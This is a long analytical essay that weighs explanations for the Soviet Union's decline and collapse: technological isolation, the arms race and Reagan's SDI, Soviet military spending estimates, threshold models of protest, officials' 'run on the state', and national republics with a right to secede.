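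### Why isolation became more expensive

The Soviet economy had been largely closed since the 1920s. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this became a much greater handicap in the late 1970s because Western companies changed how they did research and production.

As products became more complex, developing them became more expensive and more likely to fail, so companies that had guarded their technology began to share it with foreign competitors to spread the risk. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new agreements between companies a year in 1970–75, 111 in 1980–83 and 271 in 1984–87. At the same time, cheaper transport and communications allowed companies to make each component wherever it was most efficient. American outsourcing abroad rose from $49 billion in 1972 to $356 billion in 1987, though inflation accounts for a good part of the increase.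 Companies also invested more in one another's countries and took their production methods with them.

By many estimates, over 90 per cent of the corporate alliances formed in the 1980s were among companies in Western Europe, Japan and North America. The Soviet bloc had to make nearly all its components itself and pay for all its own research. For example, if a new personal computer costs $100 million to develop, that adds about $11 to the price of each machine when a country makes 8.7 million of them, and almost $2,000 when it makes 51,000. Each new generation costs more to develop, so the disadvantage of working alone keeps growing.

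Companies cooperated most in fields such as microelectronics, computers, aerospace and new materials, which also supply the military. So the argument for opening up could appeal to people who cared about consumers and to people who cared only about weapons. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, and Lev Zaikov, the Party secretary for defence matters, had made their careers in the defence industry, and both supported closer ties with Western companies. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who later joined the coup against him, complained in retrospect that in electronics "we stewed in our own juices".

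In February 1986 Gorbachev told the Party congress that transnational companies held nearly 80 per cent of the capitalist world's patents for new machinery and technology. But he first tried to avoid the problem by transferring methods from Soviet defence plants to civilian ones and increasing joint production with Eastern Europe. By 1987 both efforts were failing. The defence plants had done well largely by taking the best of everything from the rest of the economy, and no country in the bloc could match Western technology. That year the government legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it allowed foreigners to own a majority stake in joint ventures. This sequence is good evidence for Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, because the opening came after easier remedies had failed, and some of its supporters had no sympathy for Western ideas.

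### Shultz's tutorials

Shultz, the American secretary of state from 1982 to 1989 and a former economics professor, thought the Soviet Union's trouble with computers had a political cause and tried to persuade its leaders of this. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 4 November 1985 records that he read a prepared paper to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. Shultz argued that future economies would be based on information technology, and that closed societies would fall behind because information could not flow without freedom of thought and communication. He added that his argument had nothing to do with ideology.

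Shevardnadze was not persuaded. He called Soviet society the most democratic in the world, brought up American unemployment and homelessness, and said his country would build communism without American help if necessary. He never addressed the point about information, perhaps because Shultz had presented it as a reason to let more Soviet Jews emigrate, which Shevardnadze took as interference.

Shultz made the same case publicly in Paris the following year, in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He said that communist governments faced an "agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technology required and falling further behind. He called China's reforms a test of whether a closed society could open. China has since become a leading producer of computers under one-party rule, so his argument was at least too simple.

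Shultz had reason to think that Gorbachev would listen. In *The former Soviet leader opened a dialogue with the West*, he recalls noticing at their first meeting, in March 1985, how much Gorbachev enjoyed the back and forth. In *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, the historian describes what followed as a series of tutorials, for which Shultz even took pie charts to the Kremlin. Gorbachev joked that Shultz should take over the Soviet planning office. Gaddis considers Gorbachev "surprisingly receptive" and finds an echo of Shultz in *Perestroika*, the 1987 book in which Gorbachev asks how an economy can advance if it favours backward enterprises and penalises the best. In May 1988 Gorbachev arranged for Reagan to speak at Moscow State University. In a passage of the speech reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Reagan told students about a revolution whose emblem was the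 silicon chip.

This is weak evidence that the American lectures influenced Gorbachev. The sentence from *Perestroika* concerns subsidies, not information, and Soviet reformers had been complaining about the treatment of good enterprises since the 1960s. Gorbachev had also said in December 1984, before he met Shultz, that only much more intensive development would keep the country a great power. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the lectures "simply reinforced" views already popular in Moscow. That seems right, although hearing the same diagnosis from the Americans may have made it easier to believe that the West would welcome reform.

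Shultz wrongly assured Shevardnadze that greater freedom would deepen people's allegiance to the Soviet system and that fewer of them would want to leave. Six years later, the system had collapsed and every republic had left the union.

### An old lag

Soviet leaders in effect admitted that they were behind in computers when they decided to copy IBM, some twenty years before the Soviet retreat began under Gorbachev. Anyone who argues that this lag made the contest unwinnable has to explain why the retreat did not come sooner.

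Brooks and Wohlforth raise this problem against earlier versions of the argument. They answer that the cost of isolation rose sharply at just the right time for their own version, and the figures on company alliances support them. Their argument also requires that Soviet leaders recognised how serious their position was only around then. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* explains that they date this recognition to the early 1980s, reasoning that people cannot identify a trend until it has lasted for several years. That date is doubtful for economic growth, given how worried Kosygin and Brezhnev already were. It is more plausible for technology, since the officers' alarm about microelectronics does date from the early 1980s.

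But in the same few years the oil price also fell, three elderly leaders died and a much younger one took over. A different leader could have faced the same rising cost of isolation and responded by squeezing consumers to pay for Gareev's crash programme. That was the traditional Russian response, though Brooks and Wohlforth think it had become prohibitively expensive. It might well have failed, but a government can spend many years on a policy that is going to fail. The technological lag therefore does more to explain why Gorbachev turned to the West than to explain the timing.

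### What better computers could not threaten

The weapons that worried Ogarkov could have stopped Soviet tanks in Germany, but they did not make it any safer to attack a country with a secure second-strike capability. A Soviet leadership willing to be weaker and poorer than its rival could therefore have held its position.

Brooks and Wohlforth accept that nuclear weapons mattered, but think they made retreat easier to accept by giving Moscow a "margin of safety". Both points can be true, because the Soviet Union was free to ignore its lag or to give up the contest, and the technology did not determine which. It could not win the contest for equal standing with the United States, which included having an army that could dominate Europe. Losing that contest gave its leaders a reason to cut their commitments abroad, but not to give up power at home.

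Better computers would have threatened the Soviet Union's survival only if they could stop its missiles, which was the purpose of the defence system Reagan proposed in 1983. In Paris, Shultz described it as "a gigantic information processing system".

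## The view that the arms race and American pressure broke the Soviet Union

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the missile defence plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. It came on top of the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. Reagan's admirers think these policies won the Cold War. In their view, the United States deliberately drew the Soviet Union into a contest that it could not afford, so the Soviet economy did not just run down by itself.

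### The case for Reagan's strategy

Two rivals that want equal forces have to spend roughly the same amount, so the one with the smaller economy must give up a larger share of its output. If the Soviet economy was 55 per cent of the size of the American one, as the CIA thought, the Soviet Union had to spend about 1.8 per cent of its output on arms to match each 1 per cent the United States spent. The richer side can therefore hurt its rival more than itself by spending on arms, especially in fields such as computers and sensors, where the rival has to pay more for the same result.

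Peter Schweizer argued in *Victory* that Reagan's team set out to break the Soviet Union by combining new weapons and tighter controls on technology with secret aid to Solidarity and the Afghan resistance. William Inboden's *The Peacemaker* (2022) makes the argument more carefully. According to a critical review in The New Republic, Inboden thinks that détente, the 1970s policy of reducing tension, had come to favour Moscow. In his account, Reagan reversed this by building up American strength while looking for a Soviet leader who would negotiate, and the result was what Inboden calls a "negotiated surrender". This version is better than cruder ones because it is compatible with the friendly summits of Reagan's second term.

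The main documentary evidence is National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75), *U.S. Relations with the USSR*, which Reagan approved in January 1983. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia on the White House staff, drafted it. The directive set three tasks: to resist Soviet expansion, to encourage change inside the Soviet Union, and to negotiate on the basis of strict reciprocity. Its economic section comes closest to what Schweizer describes. Washington was to avoid "unduly easing the burden of Soviet resource allocation decisions", which meant denying Moscow cheap credit that would spare it the choice between weapons and consumer goods. In Afghanistan, the United States was to keep the burden on the Soviets heavy for as long as the occupation lasted.

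But the directive's primary focus was containing and reversing Soviet expansion abroad, not bringing about collapse. It called for a more pluralistic Soviet system only "within the narrow limits available to us", allowed grain sales, and offered better relations if Soviet behaviour improved. Pipes, who wrote the directive, considered the passage on internal change the key one, according to The American Spectator's *Richard Pipes*, so he may have hoped for more than it called for.

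In practice, Reagan's policy was less consistent than the directive. Boot (2024) points out in *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war* that Reagan lifted President Carter's embargo on grain sales in 1981. Reagan imposed sanctions on a Siberian gas pipeline that December and dropped them eleven months later, when European allies objected.

Reagan's officials disagreed about what he was trying to do. William Clark, his national security adviser when he approved NSDD-75, said there had been a strategy to win. Shultz denied that there was any plan to ruin the Soviet Union by outspending it. Jack Matlock, who succeeded Pipes, recalled that at a series of breakfasts for senior officials, which began in November 1983, nobody proposed trying to bring down the Soviet Union. The historian Melvyn Leffler collects this testimony in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018). On balance, Reagan's government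 wanted to squeeze the Soviet economy but probably neither intended nor expected a collapse.

However, a policy can have effects that nobody intended. The case for Reagan could still be right if the Soviet military burden was heavy, American policy made it heavier, and the burden caused the collapse. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people who have shown only the first often write as if they had shown all three.

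### How heavy the burden was

The defence burden is military spending as a share of national output. The Soviet government published a defence budget, but it was far too small to have paid for the country's visible forces, so Western analysts had to estimate the real figure.

The CIA estimated the share of Soviet output that went to the military. Its analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to estimate how many soldiers, tanks, ships and aircraft the Soviet Union had, multiplied each number by an estimated cost in roubles, and divided the total by their estimate of Soviet output. Noel Firth and James Noren, who wrote a history of these estimates, put the share at 15 per cent for 1980.

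The CIA counted Soviet weapons more accurately than it priced them. Its paper *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* mentions a puzzle that outsiders often raised. Soviet output was about half of American output and Soviet military programmes were at least as large, yet the agency estimated that the two countries spent roughly the same share of output on defence. In 1976 the CIA about doubled its estimate of the Soviet share, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. It did so because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost many more roubles than it had assumed, since the factories that made them were less efficient, and not because it had found many more weapons.

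To avoid relying on prices, the economist Clifford Gaddy measured the defence burden as the share of the workforce employed in the defence sector, which was about 20 per cent.

Defence's share of workers matches its share of output only if defence workers produce as much per head, at the prices used, as everyone else. This may not hold in a command economy, because planners can undercharge arms factories for steel and energy. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers make arms, each worker's output is really worth one unit, and planners value arms at three-quarters of their real worth. Arms then appear as 15 units out of 95, or about 16 per cent of output, although they take a fifth of the labour. A count of workers can also overstate the defence share, because Soviet defence plants made televisions and refrigerators too. Neither method accounts for the military taking the best engineers and materials.

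The gap between 15 and 20 per cent partly reflects disagreement about what "burden" means. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* argues that the burden has no single correct value in a planned economy. Market prices are a fair guide to what people could have had instead of a tank, but Soviet prices were not. What the country would have gained from fewer tanks also depended on where the resources went. Moving them into investment might have added much less than moving them into consumption, and moving research out of the military would have required drastic administrative reform. This fits Easterly and Fischer's finding that military spending did only modest harm to Soviet growth.

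Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet military spending in the early 1980s at 15 to 20 per cent of output and 40 per cent of the state budget, and call this at least four times the American level. That multiple looks too high. The CIA's figures for 1983 were 14 per cent of output for the Soviet Union and 7 per cent for the United States, or twice as much, and even Gaddy's Soviet estimate of 20 per cent would be less than three times the American figure.

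The same report estimated that the Soviet military programmes of 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, compared with American outlays of $204 billion. The Soviet Union was therefore paying for a slightly larger military effort with an economy a little over half the size of America's. It was also supporting an empire. At the start of the 1980s, the Party's Central Committee estimated that foreign aid alone took 2 per cent of output. By any of these measures, the burden was very heavy for a country at peace.

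### Whether American policy made it heavier

Most of the Soviet military burden long predated Reagan. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, Soviet military spending grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year from 1967 to 1977 and took an almost constant 11 to 13 per cent of output. The agency's report on 1983 found that the share had been roughly constant since 1965.

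Moscow restrained its military spending in the first half of the 1980s, when, under this theory, American spending should have forced it to spend more. Firth and Noren found restraint in Soviet military spending between 1973 and 1983. In October 1982, nearly two years into Reagan's presidency, Brezhnev called his commanders to the Kremlin and lectured them about keeping costs under control. His two successors kept the cap on spending.

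Firth and Noren's series does show the military burden, meaning the share of output spent on the military, rising in the early and middle 1980s. But the burden can rise even if military spending grows no faster than before. If military spending grows by 2 per cent a year and output does not grow at all, as in Khanin's gloomier figures, a burden of 15 per cent becomes 16.6 per cent after five years. The rise is therefore poor evidence of a response to Reagan, because slow economic growth would have produced it anyway.

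Gorbachev ended the cap and planned an increase for 1986–90. Because this increase followed five years of the American build-up, it is the best evidence that the build-up raised actual Soviet spending. But it is also a problem for Reagan's defenders, because a leader whom pressure had convinced to give up the contest would hardly have begun by spending more on it. The large unilateral cuts came only at the end of 1988, after Congress had held down the American defence budget for about three years.

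Even if American pressure broke the Soviet Union, Reagan may not deserve all the credit. Carter had started to increase military spending before Reagan took office, and had put arms control on hold after the invasion of Afghanistan. The New Republic cites the historian Simon Miles, who found that Soviet analysts concluded in 1985 that American policy would have been the same in a second Carter term.

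Afghanistan is the clearest case of the United States deliberately raising Moscow's costs. Joseph DeTrani, who worked for Casey at the CIA, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Reagan Did Win the Cold War* that the war was costing Moscow $4–5 billion a year by 1985. That year a new directive referred to expelling Soviet forces, and American support for the resistance grew sharply. DeTrani thinks the decisive step was supplying shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, because they convinced Moscow that it could not win.

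The sum was small, about 2 per cent of the $235 billion that the CIA estimated for the Soviet military effort in 1983. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that Stinger missiles forced the withdrawal. Gorbachev called the war a "bleeding wound" at the Party congress in February 1986, and the resistance first shot down an aircraft with a Stinger that September. The missiles probably made staying more painful for a leader who already wanted to leave. Some 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan, and the effect on their families and on the army's morale must have mattered more than the money. American aid deserves some of the credit for the withdrawal, but the withdrawal was only one part of the Soviet retreat.

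### What Moscow did about Star Wars

SDI is the part of Reagan's programme that his defenders stress most. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt it had played some role in the Soviet collapse. For years the argument about SDI's role relied on memoirs, which contradict one another. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) used a better source, the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an official who worked on arms policy for the Central Committee from 1974 to 1990.

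Soviet planners hardly reacted at first. They saw Reagan's speech as part of an American attempt to gain the ability to strike first, but SDI did not yet affect their plans for new weapons. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons and concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

The defence industry was more enthusiastic than the scientists, because an American programme gave it a good reason to ask for money. In July 1985 the leadership approved two huge packages of research on missile defence and space weapons. The stated aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case deployment proved necessary. Most of the projects were older than SDI, although on paper the packages looked like a Soviet version of it. The ministries had included nearly everything they were already doing in space, including the Mir space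 station.

One of the projects was Skif, a laser weapon for use against satellites. Work on it had begun in 1976, but by 1984 it still had no laser suitable for space. In 1985 the government ordered a launch for the following year, even if only of a mock-up. By early 1987 Gorbachev was seeking an agreement on space weapons, and the officials in charge cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft went up that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

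Meanwhile, Soviet engineers had found a cheaper response to an American missile shield. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat the shield instead of copying it. Missiles could burn their engines for less time, rotate so that a laser would not heat one spot, or carry more decoys. Other weapons could attack the American satellites. Soviet estimates put the cost of the programme for attacking satellites at about 5 per cent of that of the package of ground-based defences and less than 1 per cent of that of the space package. Moscow adopted hardly any of the measures for protecting its missiles, because the United States never deployed the shield.

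Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* publishes a Soviet briefing paper that helps explain this confidence. The briefing acknowledges that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind the United States in space-based defence, and blames poor sensors and a lack of small, fast computers. But it forecasts no full American system before 2010, and says that even then the system would in theory stop at most 99 per cent of warheads, which would let through at least 100 out of 10,000.

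Podvig concludes that SDI placed no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy. He warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what the Soviet Union built and tested. This approach is sensible, but it cannot rule out a modest cost.

He also thinks SDI hindered disarmament. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they reached no agreement. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's defenders see this as a surrender to American technology. Podvig argues that Gorbachev could drop the demand because his experts had shown him that SDI was not much of a danger. The order of events supports Podvig, since the leadership received a detailed plan of countermeasures in July 1987 and the treaty followed in December.

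### Gorbachev's warning of October 1986

The best evidence for the arms-race view dates from 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik. Gorbachev was discussing the Soviet negotiating position with Politburo colleagues, and his aide Chernyaev took notes. Gorbachev told them that the main goal was to prevent a new stage in the arms race. If they failed, they would face a race "beyond our strength" and lose it, because they were already close to their limit. In the version Brooks and Wohlforth quote, he added that Japan and West Germany might soon put their resources behind the Americans, and that the pressure on the Soviet economy would be "unbelievable".

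Gorbachev had a reason to exaggerate. He wanted to offer Reagan large concessions, and some of his colleagues were so uneasy that they warned him not to use the word, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research group that publishes declassified documents. But another leadership record from the Archive, dating from after the summit failed, describes the American belief that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union as an error. It is hard to take both statements at face value, because each suited the needs of the moment. The first helped Gorbachev argue for concessions, and the second came when the leadership was deciding how to deal with Washington after the talks had broken down.

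Even so, the warning was probably sincere. Brooks and Wohlforth find that what Gorbachev told his colleagues in private about the military burden agrees closely with the best later estimates. The warning does not conflict with Podvig's evidence either. The Soviet Union could defeat a missile shield cheaply, but matching a new generation of American aircraft, sensors and guided weapons would have been expensive.

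The pressure thesis therefore holds up only as a claim about expected costs. The American build-up gave Soviet leaders reason to think that staying in the contest would soon cost more than they could pay, at a time when they were finding out that the economy would not grow fast enough to help. It did not bankrupt the Soviet Union by making it spend more. This account fits the capped budgets of the early 1980s, because it does not depend on a surge in Soviet spending. It also fits the delay until 1988, when hopes of faster growth had faded. That December Gorbachev decided not to tell the public how large the burden was, reasoning that his cut of half a million men would then look absurdly small.

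If this view is right, a rival can start to give way before the leading state's advantage has done it any harm. But this happens only if the rival's government believes it must match the leading state in every area. If it is content with cheap countermeasures and a secure second-strike capability, the leading state's extra spending mostly hurts the leading state.

### Pressure and reassurance

Leffler thinks the build-up mattered much less than Reagan's sincere wish to talk. He argues that American strength and Soviet economic weakness had both been present at other times in the Cold War without ending it. He thinks the new element was an American president who could persuade a Soviet leader that it was safe to disarm.

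Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending to pay for reform at home, but a leader who cuts his forces has to worry that the other side will take advantage. Reagan did much to remove that worry. He wrote in his diary that he was surprised to learn that many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of America, and he told his advisers that nobody should force Gorbachev to "eat crow". At Reykjavik he pleaded with Gorbachev to allow SDI testing as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, but Chernyaev believed that this was when Gorbachev became convinced that he and Reagan could work together. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist also helped, because Gorbachev could expect Americans to stand by an agreement that Reagan had made.

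Boot draws a similar conclusion from comparing Reagan's two terms. Confrontation in the first achieved little and contributed to the war scare of 1983, while cooperation in the second was followed by treaties and the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet leadership also changed, with Gorbachev taking power within two months of Reagan's second inauguration. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko might have ignored a friendlier Reagan, and Gorbachev might have made concessions to a harsher one, so the comparison cannot show which American approach worked.

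The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went further in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), arguing that the build-up under Carter and Reagan prolonged the Cold War. They pointed out that Soviet military spending did not jump in response, and that American hostility made conciliation harder to defend in Moscow. Podvig's documents give them some support, since SDI strengthened the Soviet defence industry's case for new weapons and progress in the arms talks weakened that case. Yet before March 1985 no Soviet leader was ready to end the Cold War on terms the West would have accepted. If the build-up did prolong the Cold War, the delay was more likely a year or two than a decade.

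Reagan's defenders have reasonable replies. Leffler acknowledges that many Soviet officials and officers have credited SDI with an important role. The most prominent denials come from Gorbachev, who said in 1999 that he had not been afraid of SDI, and from Chernyaev, who thought that American arms had perhaps played no role in Soviet decisions. Neither man would have liked to admit that Reagan had forced his hand, and Chernyaev's own notes from October 1986 are hard to reconcile with his denial. William Odom, an American general who studied the Soviet army, found that the senior officers he interviewed all described military spending as more than the economy could bear.

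Defenders of this view can also argue that reassurance was part of the strategy. Negotiation was one of the three tasks in NSDD-75, and a president who had just rebuilt his own forces was in a position to be generous. Inboden argues that pressure created the need for a deal, which was then reached through diplomacy.

That may be the best way to combine the evidence, although it gives American pressure a smaller role than Inboden does. Slow growth and a burden built up over decades had already given Moscow plenty of reasons to want a deal, and competition with the United States added to them. Reagan's diplomacy better explains why Gorbachev felt able to act on those reasons when he did. Reagan ignored warnings from his own advisers, which suggests that another president might well have missed the chance.

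### From a heavy burden to collapse

All this concerns the Soviet retreat abroad. The claim that the military burden brought down the regime and the state is much weaker. The Party had carried a similar burden since the 1960s without facing any serious challenge to its rule at home, and it lost power after it had begun to reduce that burden.

The public finances do not support the claim either. According to figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collect, the budget deficit grew from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 11 per cent in 1989. For military spending to explain that increase, the defence burden would have had to rise by more than eight percentage points in three years, to about a quarter of output. No estimate shows such a rise. Most of the increase in the deficit must have had other causes, and it happened while Gorbachev was reforming the economy.

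Poorer communist states with large armies, such as North Korea, survived the same years. Boot quotes the historian Chris Miller's judgement that the Soviet economy of 1985 was wasteful and badly managed but "not in crisis". Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, recalled that when Reagan left office in January 1989 nobody in the American government was predicting free elections in Eastern Europe, let alone the end of the Soviet Union.

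Like stagnation, the burden of military spending probably helped bring about the reforms that led to the collapse. But most of that burden predated Reagan's presidency, so American pressure in the 1980s was at most a remote cause. A different Soviet leader could have responded to the same burden by cutting the army and keeping censorship. When Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, the Soviet Union was already reducing its forces and had reconciled with Washington.

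## The view that lost legitimacy and national movements brought the state down

When Lithuania declared independence, the Soviet Union had nearly four million soldiers, roughly as many as Lithuania had people. A state that much stronger than its challengers should not lose unless the people who run it stop defending it. Some historians and social scientists therefore argue that the Soviet Union collapsed because it lost legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that a government has the right to rule. In their view, too few people still thought the system worth defending, and many of the doubters held senior posts in the Party.

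### Loss of belief in the Party

The historian Martin Malia made the most sweeping case for this view in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994). He argued that the Soviet system existed to build a society without private property or markets, and that such a society could not work. In his account, the Party held power by insisting that it did work and silencing anyone who disagreed. Once people could say openly that it had failed, the Party had no other justification for ruling, so honest reform was bound to destroy the Party.

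Stephen Kotkin, another historian of the Soviet Union, also thinks the system failed from the top, but doubts that it had to fail when it did. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001) he describes a stagnant but stable country that could have lasted for years if its leaders had not tried to revive socialism. His *Uncivil Society* (2009) argues that in most of Eastern Europe the communist establishment gave up in 1989 without facing much organised opposition.

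Leon Aron, in *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union Is Wrong* (2011), points out that the Soviet Union had much the same resources in 1985 as it had ten years earlier, and that it had survived far worse hardship without relaxing its control. In his view, the new element was a moral re-examination of the country's past and present, which within a few years "hollowed out the mighty Soviet state".

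Much of the evidence for this view is testimony given after the collapse. Paine quotes the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky as saying that the rejection of communist ideology left a vacuum that decided the country's fate. But officials who outlived the Soviet Union had good reason to remember themselves as having doubted communism early on.

Ordinary people's beliefs are even harder to establish. *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (Yurchak 2005) collects the memories of people who grew up in the last Soviet decades. They had assumed that the system would last forever, yet its end did not surprise them. Yurchak, an anthropologist, attributes this to how people used official language. By the 1970s it had hardened into set phrases, and people voted for resolutions and carried banners without paying much attention to the words. Many took socialist ideals seriously and simply ignored the meetings,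 so he does not think they were lying. The routine looked permanent because everyone kept it up, but little supported it once people began to ask whether the words were true.

The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, notes that most of his respondents were well educated and in their thirties and forties. His findings are therefore better evidence about students and professionals than about miners or Uzbek farmers.

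### How hidden opposition comes into the open

The economist Timur Kuran has a more formal explanation for why such collapses surprise people. He presented it in March 1988, twenty months before the Berlin Wall opened, so he did not design it to fit the events of 1989. One of his first examples was Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure sixteen months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

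Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, separates what people want in private from what they support in public. A person who dislikes the government can hide it, which is safer but uncomfortable, or join the opposition, which is more honest but dangerous. In Kuran's model the person joins when

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S)

Here x is the person's private view of the regime, from 0 (content with it) to 1 (wants it gone), and S is the share of people the person expects to side with the opposition. N is the satisfaction of acting in line with one's private view. F is the social reward for openly siding with the opposition, and f is the reward for openly siding with the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. The left side of the formula is what a person gains in integrity by joining the opposition, and the right side is what the person loses in reputation and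 safety. The formula leaves out the hope of changing the regime because one person can hardly affect that.

As more people join the opposition, joining becomes less risky. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must be protesting before that person will join. Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies this model to Eastern Europe and illustrates it with a society of ten people. The table shows two versions of his society and, for comparison, one with a different spread of thresholds.

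| Thresholds of the ten people (per cent) | Average threshold | Number who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 53 | 2 |

The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever the others do, so 10 per cent of the group is protesting. In the first society nobody else will join at 10 per cent, so the protest stops there. In the second, one person's threshold has fallen from 20 to 10. That person joins, which raises the share to 20 per cent and brings in a third person, and the protest grows until it reaches nine people. The last person never joins, because the other nine make up only 90 per cent and that person's threshold is 100. In the third society someone also joins at 10 per cent, but nobody else will join below 30 per cent, so the protest stops at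 two people.

If an opinion poll could measure everyone's threshold, the average would be 47 in the first society and 46 in the second. In practice nobody can take such a poll, because people who fear the police also hide their views from pollsters, and they may not know how they would act until the moment comes.

This also makes a collapse hard to bring about from outside. In the first society, a foreign government could persuade the eighth person to join at 30 per cent instead of 70, and the protest would still stop at one person. To have any effect, it would have to influence the right person without knowing who that was. Open foreign backing could also raise people's thresholds, since it helps a government treat protesters as traitors.

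The example probably exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated a similar model in which people occasionally joined before enough others had joined to meet their threshold, or held back after enough had. A little randomness made outcomes more predictable, because people who joined early filled the gaps at which a protest would otherwise have stalled, and this effect grew with the size of the group. The general level of discontent should therefore matter more in a country of almost 290 million people than in a group of ten. A foreign power that made many people slightly unhappier might make a revolt more likely, though it could not choose the date.

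A critic in The New York Review of Books called Kuran's theory an "all-purpose explanation". The complaint is fair in that nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, so the theory can account for almost any revolution afterwards. The simple model also implies that a regime's bitterest enemies will speak out first, but in the Soviet Union some of the most damaging early criticism came from inside the Party.

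### A run on the state

Officials also watch what others do before they choose a side. Walder and Lu (2017), who studied the upheavals in China in 1966–67, argue that officials have a more immediate stake in the outcome of a political conflict than ordinary citizens do. When signals from their leaders change, officials can quickly stop enforcing orders, and a state with no obvious weakness can collapse.

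Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, compares the behavior of Soviet officials to a bank run. Depositors may rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank because they expect others to do so, and the bank then fails. Soviet officials controlled state factories, buildings and bank accounts. Their superiors had never monitored them well, and Gorbachev's reforms gave them more freedom. An official who stayed honest while colleagues took these assets risked being left with nothing.

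Suppose an official could steal assets worth 100, while a loyal career is worth 120 if the organisation survives and nothing if it collapses. Staying loyal is then the better choice only if the chance of collapse is below about 17 per cent. If the official expects the centre to take back half of anything stolen, stealing is worth 50, and loyalty is better until the chance of collapse reaches about 58 per cent. When a theft goes unpunished, everyone who hears about it sees collapse as more likely and punishment as less likely.

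Solnick's best example is the Komsomol, the Party's youth league. In 1987 it began letting local branches manage their own money, first as an experiment in 56 large branches. By 1989 the finances of each level were almost completely separate, and officials were moving funds into private businesses. The leadership tried to protect its share by investing in banks and companies. The Komsomol's head, Viktor Mironenko, told Solnick in March 1991 that republic branches that seceded could not claim any of this money. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian branches had closed or broken away. The central government's finances also collapsed, as the revenue forecasts in its 1991 budget proved meaningless.

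According to a review in *American Affairs*, the historian Vladislav Zubok suggests in *Collapse* (2021) that officials may have seen the property they took as payment for not defending the state by force. A Russian newspaper columnist described such an unspoken bargain as early as 1990.

In Solnick's account, officials need not have lost faith in communism, because even a convinced communist would have the same reason to take the money if he expected everyone else to desert. This explains the speed of the collapse better than Malia's argument does, and it means the centre's ability to punish mattered as much as anyone's beliefs. Solnick argues that decentralisation went further in China, but that the centre there could still monitor and discipline its officials.

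### Fifteen republics with a right to leave

The bank run helps explain why the centre failed, but not why the country split along national lines. It split that way mainly because the Soviet Union already consisted of fifteen republics, each named after a nationality. Each had its own borders, parliament and government, and Article 72 of the 1977 constitution gave it the right to secede. For decades this gave the republics no real independence, because the Party controlled all their governments. The Soviet parliament passed a law on how to secede only in April 1990, after Lithuania had declared independence. The law required a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years.

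In *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, Beissinger (2009) argues that the collapse largely consisted of making this bogus sovereignty real. Once contested elections gave the republics' parliaments some independence, nationalists could win a majority in an existing institution and declare its laws supreme, instead of having to invent new states. Because the Party had founded the union, it was also closely fused with the state, and a challenge to one became a challenge to the other.

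The pattern across the communist world supports this view. The only three communist countries that broke up after 1989, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, were all federations of national republics. Economic ruin alone does not break up a country. Democracy Paradox's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2020) gives the example of Venezuela, whose economy collapsed without any of its regions trying to leave.

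The mix of nationalities also mattered. Russians were the dominant nationality but made up only about 51 per cent of the population in the 1989 census. Soviet passports recorded each citizen's nationality, and the state appointed officials partly by nationality. By maintaining these categories, Moscow helped create the groups that later wanted to leave the Soviet Union.

### How protest spread from one nationality to another

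Beissinger studied thousands of Soviet demonstrations from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Demonstrations with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as common as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many participants. The gap between nationalist and economic protests was even wider, although living standards were falling.

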